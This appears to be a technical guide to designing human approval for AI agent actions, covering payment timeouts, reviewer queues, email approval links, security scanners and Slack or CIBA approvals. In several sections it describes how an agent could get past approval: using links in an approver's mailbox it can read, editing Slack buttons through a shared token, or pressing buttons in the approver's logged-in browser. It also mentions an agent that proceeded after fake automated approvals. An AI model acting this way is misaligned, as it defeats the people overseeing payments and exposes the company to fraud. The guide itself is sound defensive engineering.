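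Releasing held payments when nobody answers can save money at the current fraud rate, but that rate would rise once fraudsters learned that unanswered requests go through. Suppose one in 100 held payments is fraudulent, each is worth 18,400 euros, and a late payment costs 300 euros. Paying without review then loses 184 euros on average, which is less than the cost of paying late. If the company accepts this calculation despite the risk of more fraud, it should write a rule that releases such payments immediately. That avoids the wait and doesn't record an approval that nobody gave.

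Waiting for approval can do harm. For example, an agent might detect purchases on a stolen company card at two in the morning and ask to block it. If the request expires at three, the thief keeps spending. Because blocking the card is urgent and easy to undo, the company should let the agent do it without asking and have a person review the block in the morning.

A good answer is harder to find when the action is also irreversible. Suppose a shipment of fresh fish will spoil unless the company pays a new customs agent by midnight. The company needs someone on call for such payments, with minutes rather than hours between escalations. The agent could also propose a smaller step, such as paying for a night of cold storage. If nobody answers even then, the company may lose the fish if the agent cancels the payment. But if the agent paid whenever nobody answered, anyone could collect money at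 night by inventing a convincing emergency.

The agent needs to distinguish a refusal from no answer, and the approval function in Chat SDK's *Approvals* lets it do so by returning a separate value for a timeout. After a timeout, the agent should report the unpaid invoice to a person. Submitting the same request again would restart both the deadline and the sequence of reminders.

### How long requests wait

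A simple queueing model gives a rough idea of how many requests one person can handle. It assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that one reviewer handles them one at a time without a break. Decisions take 40 seconds on average but vary at random, with many short ones and a few much longer (an exponential distribution). The reviewer can then make $\mu = 90$ decisions an hour. If $\lambda$ requests arrive per hour, the average time from arrival to decision, in hours, is

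$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 67% | 2 minutes | 2 |
| 75 | 83% | 4 minutes | 5 |
| 85 | 94% | 12 minutes | 17 |

Going from 60 to 85 requests raises the workload by about 40 percent but makes the wait six times as long. At 90 or more, the reviewer never catches up, because there is no spare time to make up for any idle minute.

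Reviewing requests in a better order changes which ones wait longer, but it doesn't shorten the average wait. If ten of the 85 hourly requests are urgent and always go next, the urgent ones take about 80 seconds on average and the others about 13 and a half minutes. A second reviewer working from the same list would cut the overall average to about 52 seconds.

The model leaves out a lot, most of which makes real queues worse. Requests come in bursts. In Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, Chase points out that thousands of events can trigger agents at once. Reviewers also take breaks. If requests arrive at 60 an hour and the reviewer is away for an hour, clearing the backlog takes about two hours. At 85 an hour, it takes 17 hours. A few ten-minute calls to suppliers also lengthen the queue, even if the average decision still takes 40 seconds.

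Screens that prompt more careful review also lengthen the wait. If the average decision takes 50 seconds, the wait at 60 requests an hour rises from two minutes to five, and at 85 an hour the backlog grows by 13 requests every hour.

In the model, the hundredth decision is also as good as the first. But a reviewer who handles 60 requests an hour reaches the fiftieth in less than an hour, and at that stage Anthropic's testers caught very few dangerous commands. Reviewers facing a long queue may also decide faster, which shortens waiting times but makes the decisions worse. A company should therefore reduce the number of requests or add reviewers before it asks people to speed up.

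### Bulk approval

Suppose the inbox groups 30 supplier payments and offers an "Approve all" button. These are 30 separate requests, unlike a single request that covers 200 records, so the button should create 30 separate approvals. The screen sends the identifier and fingerprint of every payment it displayed, and the software checks each one as if the finance lead had approved it individually. Payments that arrived or changed after the screen loaded stay open. The finance lead sees the result, for example "28 approved, 1 changed, 1 already rejected by your deputy".

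Developers should test what happens when the approver rejects one payment and approves the other 29. In *HITL*, a thread on LangChain's forum, elozano98 reported that rejecting one action rejected the whole batch. A reply confirmed this for the JavaScript version but not the Python one, and proposed a fix. In the batched mode described in LangChain's interface guide, the agent resumes only after the person has decided on every action, so one payment that needs a phone call would delay the other 29.

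The same guide advises developers to make approval easiest, with one click to approve and longer steps only for rejecting and editing. That is reasonable for a draft email, but for payments it makes tired people more likely to approve a request they should reject. Rejecting a payment should be at least as easy as approving it. Bulk approval should leave out any request that needs individual checking, such as a payment to a new account. If invoice 4471 is among the 30, the button should read "Approve 29" and the inbox should show 4471 separately.

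### Two reviewers and outdated requests

If the finance lead and the deputy open invoice 4471 at the same time, the database accepts only the first decision. The inbox can also help them avoid both phoning the supplier by showing "Opened by the finance lead at 10:05". This notice should not lock the request, because the finance lead may lose signal on a train with the request open, and a lock would then block the deputy. If the deputy approves and the finance lead has doubts, the screen should show whether the payment has started and, if it hasn't, offer a way to stop it.

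A request can also become pointless while it waits. For example, a colleague may have paid invoice 4471 through the bank's website, so approving the request would pay it twice. The software should therefore check the invoice's status when someone opens the request, as well as just before the payment. If the invoice is already paid, the software can set the request's deadline to the current time, so that it expires with "invoice already paid" as the reason. The agent gets the same reason and does not propose the payment again.

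Closed requests should remain in a searchable history. If a finance lead taps yesterday's notification for a request that has since closed, the link should open a page that explains what happened and has no approve button.

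## One-time links in email

Many approval emails contain one-time links labelled "Approve" and "Reject", and opening either one settles the request. Each link can settle only one request, and only once. Its web address contains a long, hard-to-forge string called a token, and the server accepts a decision from anyone who presents it. A finance lead on a train can therefore answer without opening the approval inbox or typing a password.

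Two other kinds of link look much the same in an email. A login link, or magic link, replaces a password. The login software company Stytch explains that its token represents one login attempt and that the server invalidates it when the person signs in. A deep link has no token. It is the ordinary address of one page, such as `/requests/req-812`, which the server shows only to someone who has logged in.

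| Link | What the address contains | What a stranger who obtains it can do |
|---|---|---|
| One-time link | A token for one decision | Approve or reject that request |
| Login link | A token for one login | Enter the account and do whatever its owner can |
| Deep link | The number of the request | Reach a login page |

### Building the token

One way to build the token is to put the facts about the request into it and protect them with a secret key. For invoice 4471, the server first writes a short text (with the long values abbreviated here):

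```json
{"approver":"finance-lead","expires":"2026-10-09T12:00:00+02:00","fingerprint":"5e1f...c07a","random":"q7Zt...9wB","request":"req-812"}
```

The request number stops anyone from using the token for a different request. The fingerprint limits the token to the version of the payment that the email described. The approver is the person the email went to, and the expiry should be no later than the request's own deadline. The random value makes every link different, so the server can cancel the link in Monday's email without cancelling the one in Tuesday's reminder. If the email has separate approve and reject links, this text should also include the answer, or somebody could turn a reject link into an approve link by changing one word.

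Next, the server computes a keyed hash, which depends on a secret key as well as on the text. The usual method is called HMAC. For a text $p$ and a key $K$, it is

$$\mathrm{HMAC}_K(p)=H\big((K\oplus b)\,\|\,H((K\oplus a)\,\|\,p)\big)$$

where $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, $\|$ joins two strings, and $\oplus$ combines the key bit by bit with the fixed constants $a$ and $b$. The simpler $H(K\,\|\,p)$ is unsafe, as Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned on a mailing list of the W3C, a web standards body. SHA-256 works through a text block by block, and its output is its internal state after the last block. Anyone who has the hash of one text can therefore continue the calculation and get a valid hash for a longer text, without knowing the key. The outer hash in HMAC prevents this.

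Finally, the server encodes the text and the hash in URL-safe characters, joins them with a dot and puts the result in the link. When someone opens the link, the server recomputes the hash from the text, compares it with the link's hash and checks the expiry. West gives working code for these steps in *How to Safely Trigger API Calls from an Email Link*. His comparison always takes the same time, because if it stopped at the first wrong character, an attacker could tell from the timing how many characters were right. He also warns that anyone with the link can read the text inside it, so the text should not contain bank details.

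Developers call this a signed token. The alternative is a random token, which contains no facts. *Build scanner-safe double opt-in* (Copes, 2026) uses one to confirm newsletter subscriptions. The server generates 32 random bytes, which gives a 43-character token with $2^{256}$ possible values, too many to guess. It emails the token and stores only a keyed hash of it. When someone presents a token, the server hashes it and looks for a match. A thief who copies the database cannot recover the links from the hashes. For an approval, the server would keep the approver, the fingerprint and the expiry in the stored request.

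### Why single use needs a server record

A signature alone cannot make a link work only once. The check depends on the token, the key and the current time, so it gives the same result for every click until the link expires. To reject a second click, the server has to change some stored state after the first.

West recommends signed links because they need no database lookup, but later in the same article he tells developers to track used tokens or check the state of the request before acting. Kehoe, in *Using callback URLs for approval emails with AWS Step Functions*, describes his tool for generating one-time links for Amazon's workflow service as "stateless", but the workflow service still keeps a record in the waiting step that the link completes. Gupta, in *Email as the Human-in-the-Loop for AI Agents*, keeps decisions in the server's memory and points out that a restart erases them.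 After a restart, a link used an hour earlier would still pass the signature and expiry checks.

An approval system already has the record it needs, because the conditional database update described earlier accepts a decision only while the request is pending. A signature still lets the server refuse invented or altered links without querying the database, and it lets a separate mail service create links that the approval service checks with a shared key. But anyone who steals that key can forge links for every request, and replacing the key cancels every link already sent. For a company with a single approval service, random tokens are simpler and safer.

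### What possession of a link proves

Someone who opens a valid one-time link has shown only that they had access to the email or to another copy of the link. The W3C calls such links capability URLs. Tennison's *Good Practices for Capability URLs* notes that they give access to anyone who has them and are easy to pass on, which can be an advantage when people share a document. In an approval system, this is a weakness. If the finance lead forwards the email to a buyer to ask whether they know the new account, the buyer can approve the payment, and the record will name the finance lead.

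A shared mailbox has the same problem on a larger scale, since everyone who reads `accounts@` can use every link in it. An agent may also have access to the approver's mail. Yue had connected OpenClaw to her main inbox, and an agent with that access could open the approval link for its own request. An email link is out-of-band (sent over a channel the agent can neither read nor alter) only if the agent has no access to the approver's mail.

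Browsers also keep the address in their history and may sync it to other devices. Any script the page loads from another company can read the address, which is one reason van Kesteren (2014) wrote that capability URLs "leak like crazy" unless developers are careful. W3C's *Capability URLs* mentions a case in which private links from document-sharing services reached third parties and exposed confidential files.

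The sample code in the AWS tutorial *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions* writes the token and the complete approve and reject links to its logs. Anyone who can read those logs while a request is waiting can approve it.

Copes lists several precautions. The page should load nothing from other sites, tell the browser not to store it or pass on its address, and send the token in the body of the form rather than in the address. The token should not appear in the access log. A short expiry also helps. None of this prevents someone from forwarding the email.

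### Software that opens links first

A link scanner is security software that opens the links in an email to check them, often before the recipient does. Microsoft Defender includes one called Safe Links, which scans addresses before delivery and checks them again when the recipient clicks. Under the recommended settings, it holds a message until the scan is complete.

In July 2023, an organisation found that its workflow requests were being approved automatically as soon as the approval emails arrived (Kwitny, 2023, *Possible major problem with MS Defender scanning/clicking links*). The emails came from an older Microsoft product and listed the "Approve" link first and the "Reject" link second. When Kwitny swapped the links, every request was rejected instead. He then logged the network addresses of the visitors and concluded that Microsoft Defender was opening the links.

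Another participant told Kwitny that his process had no authorisation, since anyone who could guess a link could use it. Kwitny replied that nobody could guess the links, because they contained long random identifiers. He was right, but this did not help, because the scanner read the links in the email.

Kwitny worked around the problem by turning off the anti-phishing checks for messages from the sending address. He acknowledged that an outsider could then fake that address to get past them. The Plugin People's *Security Scanners consuming one time links*, a help page for an email add-on to the ticket system Jira, also recommends exempting the links. In the cases it describes, the scanner opens the link after the person has clicked, so the approval is genuine but the person sees a warning that the token has already been used. An approver cannot tell from this warning whether they approved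 the request themselves or the scanner did so before they read the email.

Scanners that only open links follow the rules of the web. A browser sends a GET request to fetch a page and a POST request to submit a form or ask for a change. The HTTP standard calls GET "safe", which means that whoever sends it is asking only to read something and is not responsible if the server also changes something. This lets browsers load pages in advance and search engines explore the web. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference for web developers, makes the application responsible for ensuring that a GET request does not change its state, so an approve link that acts as soon as it opens breaks this rule.

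### How unsubscribe links solved a similar problem

Mailing lists had this problem before approval emails did. Each message can carry an unsubscribe link in a standard header, and anti-spam software kept fetching these links and unsubscribing people who wanted to stay. List owners added a confirmation page, but this made leaving harder, so some annoyed readers reported the mail as spam instead.

*Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2017), the internet standard RFC 8058, solved this with a POST request. The sender adds a second header showing that it supports one-click unsubscribing. When the reader presses "unsubscribe", the mail program sends a POST to the unsubscribe URL with the fixed text `List-Unsubscribe=One-Click`. A GET to the same URL can still open an ordinary page. The standard forbids mail software from sending the POST without the user's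 consent, and recommends including a hard-to-forge part in the URL.

RFC 8058 is a good model for separating reading from acting, but not for establishing who acted. It forbids cookies and login details in the request, and anyone with access to the message can unsubscribe the recipient. That is tolerable for unsubscribing because the recipient can subscribe again, but the company may never recover 18,400 euros.

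At the login service Auth0, a GET request could unblock an account. Auth0 blocks an account when it suspects that someone is guessing the password, and emails the owner a link to unblock it. Some owners clicked the link and read "The URL can be used only once", although their accounts were already unblocked. According to Auth0's *Brute-Force Unblock Link in Emails Consumed by Security Scanners*, last updated in July 2024, security software had opened the links first, which used them up, and there was no workaround.

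Lifting the block was a more serious problem than the confusing message. The block exists to stop an attacker, and the scanner lifted it without the owner's consent, possibly while the attack was still going on. If invoice 4471 used the same design, a scanner could approve the payment, and the finance lead could then press "Reject" and learn that somebody had already used the link.

### Scanners that run scripts

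Requiring a POST may not stop email scanners from using up a link if the page sends the POST itself, which some developers tried in order to keep the convenience of a single click. In the Stack Exchange discussion *Do mail servers follow links in emails* (2019), a developer made his login page submit its form automatically when it loaded. This worked with his client's scanner, which opened the page but did not run its script. In June 2021, another user reported that Microsoft now seemed to run software that submitted such forms.

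Bert Hubert ran into the same behaviour while building a website that follows the Dutch parliament. A user could not log in and kept getting an error that the link had already been used. *Shifting Cyber Norms* (berthub.eu, 2024 or later) shows the server log. A machine at a Microsoft address, identifying itself as an ordinary browser, had loaded the page and run its script, which sent a POST request. The server accepted that request and rejected the user's own attempt.

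Hubert thinks this seriously violates what developers could expect, because a POST is supposed to have effects. He also concedes that, more charitably, the page could be at fault for turning a visit into an action. Scanners have a good reason to run scripts, since a phishing page can look harmless until its script loads the real content.

Later reports describe the same behaviour. *Why are email security filters auto-clicking links in opt-in emails with Javascript* (2025, revised October 2026), by the email software company Suped, says that filters can render a page, run its scripts and trigger an automatic submission. None of these reports describes a scanner pressing a visible button, but Hubert expects that to happen eventually, and Suped warns that scanners can simulate mouse and touch events. A POST alone is therefore weak evidence that a person made the decision.

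### Would it help to accept repeated clicks?

Hubert's remedy is to assume that scanners will complete any action they can, and to let the real user complete it again. This works well for login links, because the scanner logs in on its own machine and does nothing with the session, and the user can then log in too. However, a stolen link also works more than once until it expires.

The remedy works less well for confirming an email address. A Stack Exchange answer points out that an attacker could register someone else's address on a website, and that the victim's antivirus software would then confirm the registration.

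Accepting a second click does not work for approvals, because a scanner's first click can trigger the action. If a scanner approves invoice 4471 at 10:01, the execution gate can send the money before the finance lead opens the email. If the finance lead then clicks at 10:20, accepting that click only shows them a confirmation instead of an error message. A false rejection does less damage, but it still closes the request. The agent then has to submit the payment again, and the scanner may reject that request too.

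Developers have tried other remedies:

- **Detecting scanners.** Descope's *Checking for Email Scanners* describes login software that shows suspected scanners a page with a button, while people go straight through. Suped considers the usual signals unreliable, since scanners can look like normal browsers and their network addresses change. An undetected scanner uses up a login link in one case and approves a payment in the other.
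- **Adding a puzzle.** A CAPTCHA asks visitors to prove that they are human. Hubert warns that it annoys users and may lead Microsoft to treat the site as suspicious.
- **Asking for a code.** Suped recommends that riskier confirmations require the person to type a short code from the email, which scanners do not normally do. But anyone else who can read the email can type the code, including an agent with access to the mailbox.
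- **Requiring a button.** West began using a confirmation page after scanners had silently approved requests in one of his own systems. The link opens the page, and only pressing its button sends the POST. He says this has worked against every such program he has encountered.

The button is worth having and is enough for a newsletter, but it doesn't verify who presses it. A colleague with a forwarded email can press it as easily as the finance lead. Copes notes that his own version will also accept the form from an automated program that submits a valid token.

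### A link that only opens the request

These failures lead to three requirements for a safe design. Opening the link must not change anything, because software can open it before a person does. Having the link must not give anyone the right to decide, since links leak. An identified person must make the decision through a deliberate act, after having a chance to read the request. For invoice 4471, the design would work as follows.

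1. The email says that a payment needs a decision and contains one deep link, "View request". It has no approve or reject links and no token.
2. A GET request to that address from someone who is not logged in returns a login page. A scanner gets no further than this.
3. After the login, the server returns the finance lead to the request, not to the home page, and checks that they are its approver.
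4. The page displays the payment from the stored record, with the account comparison and the consequence statement.
5. The finance lead presses a button, which sends a POST. The server checks the login, the approver and the fingerprint, and then makes the conditional update.

The form on the page could look like this:

```html
<form method="post" action="/requests/req-812/decision">
  <input type="hidden" name="fingerprint" value="5e1f...c07a">
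  <input type="hidden" name="form_token" value="Vt3k...e2M">
  <button name="decision" value="reject">Reject</button>
  <button name="decision" value="approve">
    Pay 18,400.00 EUR to the new account
  </button>
</form>
```

Each button sends its own decision, so a script that submits the form without pressing a button sends none. The server should refuse such a request instead of assuming approval.

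The `form_token` field protects against cross-site request forgery. A hostile page in another tab could make the browser send the POST while the finance lead is logged in, and the browser would normally attach the login cookie. The request fails because the hostile page cannot read the random value the server put into the real form. Copes leaves this protection out of his newsletter form, where nobody is logged in, but says that actions behind a login still need it.

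The server must also make it clear when an approver is logged in to the wrong account. Atlassian, which makes Jira, has a bug report about an approver whose browser was logged in to a different account. Pressing "Approve" opened the ticket but recorded no approval and showed no error. The finance lead could leave such a page believing that they had answered. The page should name the account in use and, if it belongs to someone else, explain that the account's owner cannot decide the request.

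With this design, a forwarded email or leaked log entry reveals only a request number. A random token in the link would add almost no security, so the company doesn't need one-time links.

The design does not prevent phishing. A fraudster can copy the email and link to a fake login page, and people who log in from emails every day may not notice, so the approver should always be able to reach the same request by opening the approval inbox directly. The design also does not help if the agent controls the approver's browser while the approver is logged in, because the agent could then press the button itself.

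### Where published designs fall short

Developers who look for an example of email approval will often find one that treats the first click as the decision, as AWS's tutorial does. Its approve link sends a GET request and requires no login. No matter who opens the link, the workflow records "Approved! Task approved by" followed by the email address the developer entered during setup. If an email scanner opened a link sent to a finance lead at that address, the record would still name the finance lead as the approver.

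The tutorial's email also tells the reader to "check the following information", but only the name of the workflow run and the two links follow. A person who checked these would still not know what they were approving.

AWS gives better advice to developers of AI agents. Its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* says that reviewers should see the context of a decision and approve it in the same authenticated interface, and that the log should identify them. It then offers the tutorial as a worked example, although the tutorial's code meets few of these requirements.

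Kehoe's tool accepts a GET or a POST and requires no login either. In his sample, the name of the person who rejected a request comes from the workflow's input, not from whoever opened the link. Serverless Land's *Human in the Loop (AWS CDK)* is another AWS example whose links resume the workflow when someone clicks them.

Gupta's design is more careful and was written for AI agents. In his example, an agent wants to email a workaround to 12 customers, and the approver sees the message, the reason and some of the recipients. He rejects approval by replying "APPROVE" because senders can be faked and mail programs add text that confuses the software. His links are signed and expire after 24 hours. But he writes that "The signed URL is the authentication", and the click itself records the decision. The signature proves only that his server created the link, so the signature check also passes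 when a scanner opens it. He acknowledges that the system is only as secure as the approver's inbox.

Atlassian lets customers choose how approval emails work, as its *Approve and Decline buttons missing from Jira Service Management approvals notification* explains. The emailed buttons can work without a login or require one, or the email can leave them out, so that the approver has to open the request to decide. Ocando Espinoza reports in *Prevent automatic Approval/Decline due to email security scanner link clicks* that email security scanners have approved and declined requests by clicking buttons that required no login. His workaround is to switch to one of the other two settings.

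| Design | What a click in the email does | Login required | Can a scanner decide by opening the link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS tutorial | Records the decision | No | Yes |
| Kehoe | Records the decision | No | Yes |
| Gupta | Records the decision | No | Yes |
| West | Opens a page with a button | No | No |
| Atlassian, buttons without login | Records the decision | No | Yes |
| Atlassian, buttons with login | Records the decision once the person has logged in | Yes | No |
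| Atlassian, "View request" only | Opens the request | Yes | No |

Only the last row matches the safe design. The design in the row above it identifies the approver, but someone who is already logged in can approve from the email without seeing the full request. Microsoft's workflow product comes close to the safe design when the recipient's mail program cannot display the product's approval buttons. The email then contains links to a web portal where the recipient responds, according to Microsoft's *Issues with flow approval emails in Outlook Desktop and Web*.

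### The cost of logging in

Requiring a login causes delays. In *Support secure approve and reject actions from internal approval emails*, Naisawald asks the makers of Hive, a work-management program, to add approve and reject controls to emails. He reports that occasional approvers at ANB Bank have to open Hive and sign in first, which leads to delays and mistakes. Occasional approvers are also the most likely to have forgotten their password.

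But his request also requires controls against forwarded links, reused tokens and scanners, and a record of the approver's verified identity. A link can't do all this by itself because it identifies the email, not the person, so something else has to check who is holding the phone.

For people who approve often, the time spent logging in depends mostly on how long a login lasts. If the finance lead makes 1,000 decisions a quarter and each login takes 20 seconds, logging in for every decision would take about five and a half hours, while logging in once each working day would take about 20 minutes. The company can keep the ordinary login valid for a day and ask for step-up authentication, a fresh proof of identity, only for actions such as paying a new account.

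Some delays come from configuration rather than design. A common cookie setting, `SameSite=Strict`, stops the browser from sending the login cookie when a visitor arrives from another site. Microsoft notes that people who open links from its chat program Teams may have to log in again because the link scanner redirects them from its own page. Developers should test approval links from the mail and chat programs their approvers use, with scanning switched on.

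For some actions, the login is not worth the trouble. If an agent asks whether to book a delivery slot and a mistake costs a small fee, a one-time link that opens a page with a button is good enough. The company could also let people reject a payment this way, since a false rejection usually causes a delay rather than a loss. It should then record that someone with the link rejected the payment, without naming the finance lead.

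## Notifications whose buttons call the backend

A decision button appears in a chat message, an email or a phone notification. Pressing it sends the approver's answer to the company's approval service without opening a web page. Decision buttons suit small decisions, such as whether an agent may book a delivery slot for 35 euros. They also avoid two weaknesses of one-time links. Link scanners have no link to open, and the platform that relays the answer can usually report which account pressed the button.

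### When a message is out-of-band

An approval request is out-of-band if it is sent over a separate channel from the one the agent works in, and the agent can't read or alter it there. Login systems use the term more loosely: an older edition of the NIST guidelines, hosted by OpenID Foundation Japan, describes an out-of-band authenticator as a physical device that the login service reaches over a distinct channel. The finance lead's phone fits that description, but it adds no protection if it shows a Slack message that the agent can edit.

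Whether a Slack message is out-of-band therefore depends on which tokens the agent holds in that workspace. A token is a key, tied to one account, that lets a program act in Slack.

| What the agent holds | What it can do to an approval request |
|---|---|
| No access to the conversation | Nothing |
| Its own token, with access to the same channel | Read the request and post a comment or a lookalike beside it |
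| The token of the app that posts the requests | Rewrite the text and the buttons |
| A browser logged in as the approver | Press the button |
| The secret with which Slack signs presses | Forge a press by anyone, without using Slack |

Only the first row is out-of-band. In the second row, the agent could write "I phoned the supplier and the new account is fine" just below the request for invoice 4471.

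The third row is worse. According to Slack's *chat.update method*, a token can edit only the messages that its own account posted, so giving the agent a separate token protects the request from editing. If the agent shares the approval app's token, it could replace the button in the message about the delivery slot with one that refers to invoice 4471. The finance lead would press it believing they were approving 35 euros, Slack would report a genuine press, the fingerprint would match, and the company would pay 18,400 euros. Slack doesn't mark the message as edited if the change uses blocks, its format for laying out text and buttons.

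Developers can test whether an approval channel is out-of-band by trying to read, change and answer a request with each credential the agent can reach. If any attempt works, the channel is not out-of-band. The usual remedy is a separate Slack app that sends requests to the approver as direct messages, with its token and secret stored where the agent cannot get them.

### Why the press should not go through the agent

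Some chat-based agents receive a button press as another message in the conversation. The model then has to decide whether a message is a real approval or just text that appears to give one, such as a supplier's email saying that the finance lead has agreed. Astra sometimes went ahead after messages that it had recognised as automated. If the button calls the approval service directly, the model doesn't make that judgement.

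A separate approval service can also store the decision before anything else happens. Agno, a framework for building agents, handles Slack button approvals on the same server that runs the agent. Agno's *Slack Interactions* warns that the work after a button press runs as a background task in the same process. If the server restarts during that task, the work can be lost, because Agno acknowledges Slack's repeated deliveries without processing them again.

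### From a press in Slack to a booking

Suppose the finance lead receives the message "Book the delivery slot on Tuesday at 14:00 for 35 euros?" and presses "Approve". Slack sends a POST request to the Request URL, an address that the developer registered for the app. Shortened, the content looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "block_actions",
  "api_app_id": "A-APPROVALS",
  "team": {"id": "T-COMPANY"},
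  "user": {"id": "U-FINANCE-LEAD"},
  "actions": [
    {"action_id": "approve", "value": "req-815:9b2e...41d0"}
  ]
}
```

According to Slack's *block_actions payload*, `value` is whatever the app put into the button when it created the message. Here it holds the request number and the action fingerprint, so pressing the button refers to the version that the message described.

**The signature.** Anyone who discovered the Request URL could send the same text with the finance lead's user ID, so the service first has to check that it came from Slack. Slack and the app share a signing secret $K$. Each request carries a timestamp $t$ and a signature, which Slack computes from the timestamp and the request body $b$:

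$$s=\mathrm{HMAC}_K(\texttt{v0:}\,\|\,t\,\|\,\texttt{:}\,\|\,b)$$

The service computes the same value and compares the two. It must use the body exactly as it arrived, because parsing it and writing it out again may change the spacing or the order of the fields. Slack also recommends rejecting any request whose timestamp differs from the server's clock by more than five minutes, which stops someone from copying a genuine request and resending it the next day. A copy sent within five minutes would still pass this check, but the approval request is no longer pending by then, so the conditional database update rejects it. Instead of checking signatures, the company's web server can check a certificate that Slack presents when it connects.

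A valid signature shows that Slack sent the request, but not that the person who pressed the button may approve the action. If the message is in a shared channel, every member can press the button. The service therefore looks up the workspace and user ID in a table that links chat accounts to employees, and checks that this employee is the approver or a current deputy. It should not rely on display names, which people can change. Cloudflare's sample approval page skips this check. Its approve button sends the fixed name "admin", and the server accepts whatever name it receives, so the log would record every approval under "admin".

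**The acknowledgement.** The app must reply to Slack within three seconds, or the person sees an error. An approval service should record the decision first, then acknowledge, then make the booking. Slack advises developers to acknowledge before they query a database, which is sensible for most apps, but if an approval service does this and crashes before the database update, the decision is lost and the finance lead sees no error. Recording the decision is a single database command that normally takes a few milliseconds. If the database is slow, the finance lead sees an error and presses again, which does no harm.

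Slack's request usually includes a temporary address, the `response_url`, which the service can use to replace the original message. The service should first replace the buttons with "Approved by the finance lead at 9:07, booking in progress" and later report whether the booking worked. The address accepts up to five messages within 30 minutes. If the company sends its payments overnight, the address will have expired, so the service must report the final result through Slack's ordinary update method, using the message's channel and timestamp, which it must have stored earlier.

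A "Reject" button can open a small form for entering the reason. To open it, the service needs an identifier from Slack that expires after three seconds and works only once.

### Buttons in email and on the phone

Outlook and Gmail can show buttons inside an email if the sender has registered with Microsoft or Google. When the user presses a button, the mail provider's server notifies the approval service, as in Slack, and includes a signed token. An agent that can only read the mailbox cannot produce this token, so these buttons are safer than links.

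Microsoft's token identifies the user who pressed the button. Google's token shows that the request came from Google but doesn't identify the reader, so the service has to infer who it was from a random value it put in that particular email. Other mail programs may show neither kind of button, so the email also needs a "View request" link.

Apple's or Google's push service delivers a phone notification but does not carry the answer back. When the finance lead presses a button, the phone wakes the company's app in the background, and the app sends the answer to the approval service using its own login.

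| Button | Who calls the approval service | What identifies the person |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | Slack's server | Slack user ID |
| Outlook | Microsoft's server | Signed token that names the user |
| Gmail | Google's server | Random value in the email |
| Company's phone app | The app itself | The app's login |

The app has only a short time to finish the call to the backend, and on a train the connection may fail. The notification has usually disappeared by then, so the finance lead will assume that the answer went through. If the app gets no confirmation, it should show a new notification, "Your decision was not sent". It should not save the approval and send it an hour later, when the finance lead may have changed their mind. A press also identifies only the account logged in on the phone, and anyone may be able to press the button on a locked phone unless the app requires unlocking.

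### A standard for asking on another device

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard way for one system to request a person's approval on another device. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who uses their own phone to authorise a payment at a shop's terminal. The OpenID Foundation publishes the standard and also has a version for financial services.

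Three parties take part. The client is the system that wants the approval, the OpenID Provider is the login service that knows the user, and the authentication device is usually the user's phone. For invoice 4471, the client should be the approval service. It sends a request directly to the provider, shown here without encoding or the client's own credentials:

```text
POST /bc-authorize

scope=openid payments
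login_hint=finance-lead@example.com
binding_message=PAY 18400 EUR INV 4471
requested_expiry=600
```

The `scope` is the kind of access the client wants. The request must identify the user in exactly one of three ways, here by email address. The provider immediately returns a hard-to-guess identifier, the `auth_req_id`, and the number of seconds until it expires. The provider then contacts the finance lead on their phone, checks their identity and asks for a decision.

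The binding message is a short text that appears on both devices so the user can check that the phone prompt belongs to the transaction in front of them. The standard's example is the code `W4SCT`. A shopper can compare that code with the one on the terminal, but the finance lead on the train has no second screen, so the message has to describe the payment instead. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity network, makes the binding message mandatory in its profile and requires a readable statement of purpose.

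The binding message is plain text that should be fairly short. The core standard has no separate fields for an amount or a bank account, although profiles may add some, so despite its name the message does not tie the approval to an exact action. The approval service therefore has to store the `auth_req_id` with the action fingerprint.

The client can get the result in three ways. In poll mode, it repeatedly requests the result from the provider, by default at most once every five seconds, which could mean 2,880 requests over a four-hour wait. In ping mode, the provider notifies the client when an answer is ready, and the client then fetches it. In push mode, the provider sends the client the full result. Ping mode suits long waits and is safer than push, because a forged notification carries no result and only makes the client check with the provider.

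| Provider's answer | Meaning | What the approval service should do |
|---|---|---|
| `authorization_pending` | The user has not finished | Keep waiting |
| `slow_down` | The client asks too often | Wait at least five seconds longer between requests |
| `access_denied` | The user refused | Record a rejection |
| `expired_token` | Time ran out | Leave the approval request open until its own deadline |
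| Tokens | The user proved who they are and agreed | Record the approval, if the stored fingerprint still matches |

In the standard's example, the provider's answer expires after 120 seconds, which is long enough at a shop's till but not for someone whose phone has no signal. If the phone prompt expires, the payment should stay in the inbox, and the service can start a new prompt when the finance lead opens the payment.

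A successful result includes an access token, which lets its holder use a service such as the payment system. The agent should never receive this token, because the agent could use it for other payments unless the payment system limits the token to invoice 4471.

### The IBM, Auth0 and Yubico design

In March 2026, IBM described a way to use CIBA with AI agents. It developed the method with the login company Auth0 and with Yubico, which makes hardware security keys. A "consent engine" applies the company's rules to each action that IBM's agents propose. Routine actions go ahead. For a high-risk action, Auth0 sends a CIBA request to the responsible person, who sees text such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X" and approves or rejects it. For the riskiest actions, that person must also tap a YubiKey, a small device that holds a signing key.

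The design is right to have rules outside the model decide when to ask, to send the question to a separate device, and to let most actions proceed without approval. One weakness is that the text in its example includes the vendor's name but not the bank account, so the approver would not see that the account had changed. Tapping the key would give the company better evidence of who approved the fraudulent payment but would not prevent the payment.

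IBM calls the model "industry-first" and claims that it provides non-repudiation, meaning proof that a specific, verified person authorised the action. IBM offers no test results to support these claims. A tap shows that somebody touched the key, but whether it was the right person depends on how the company issued the key and whether using it also requires a PIN.

In TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, a Yubico product manager argues for hardware keys, claiming that attackers routinely intercept push approvals through social engineering or SIM-swapping, in which a fraudster takes over the victim's phone number. Social engineering is a real danger, but SIM-swapping mainly affects codes sent by text message. *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA*, a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists SIM-swapping as not applicable to app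 notifications that use number matching.

### Lost notices, late presses and old buttons

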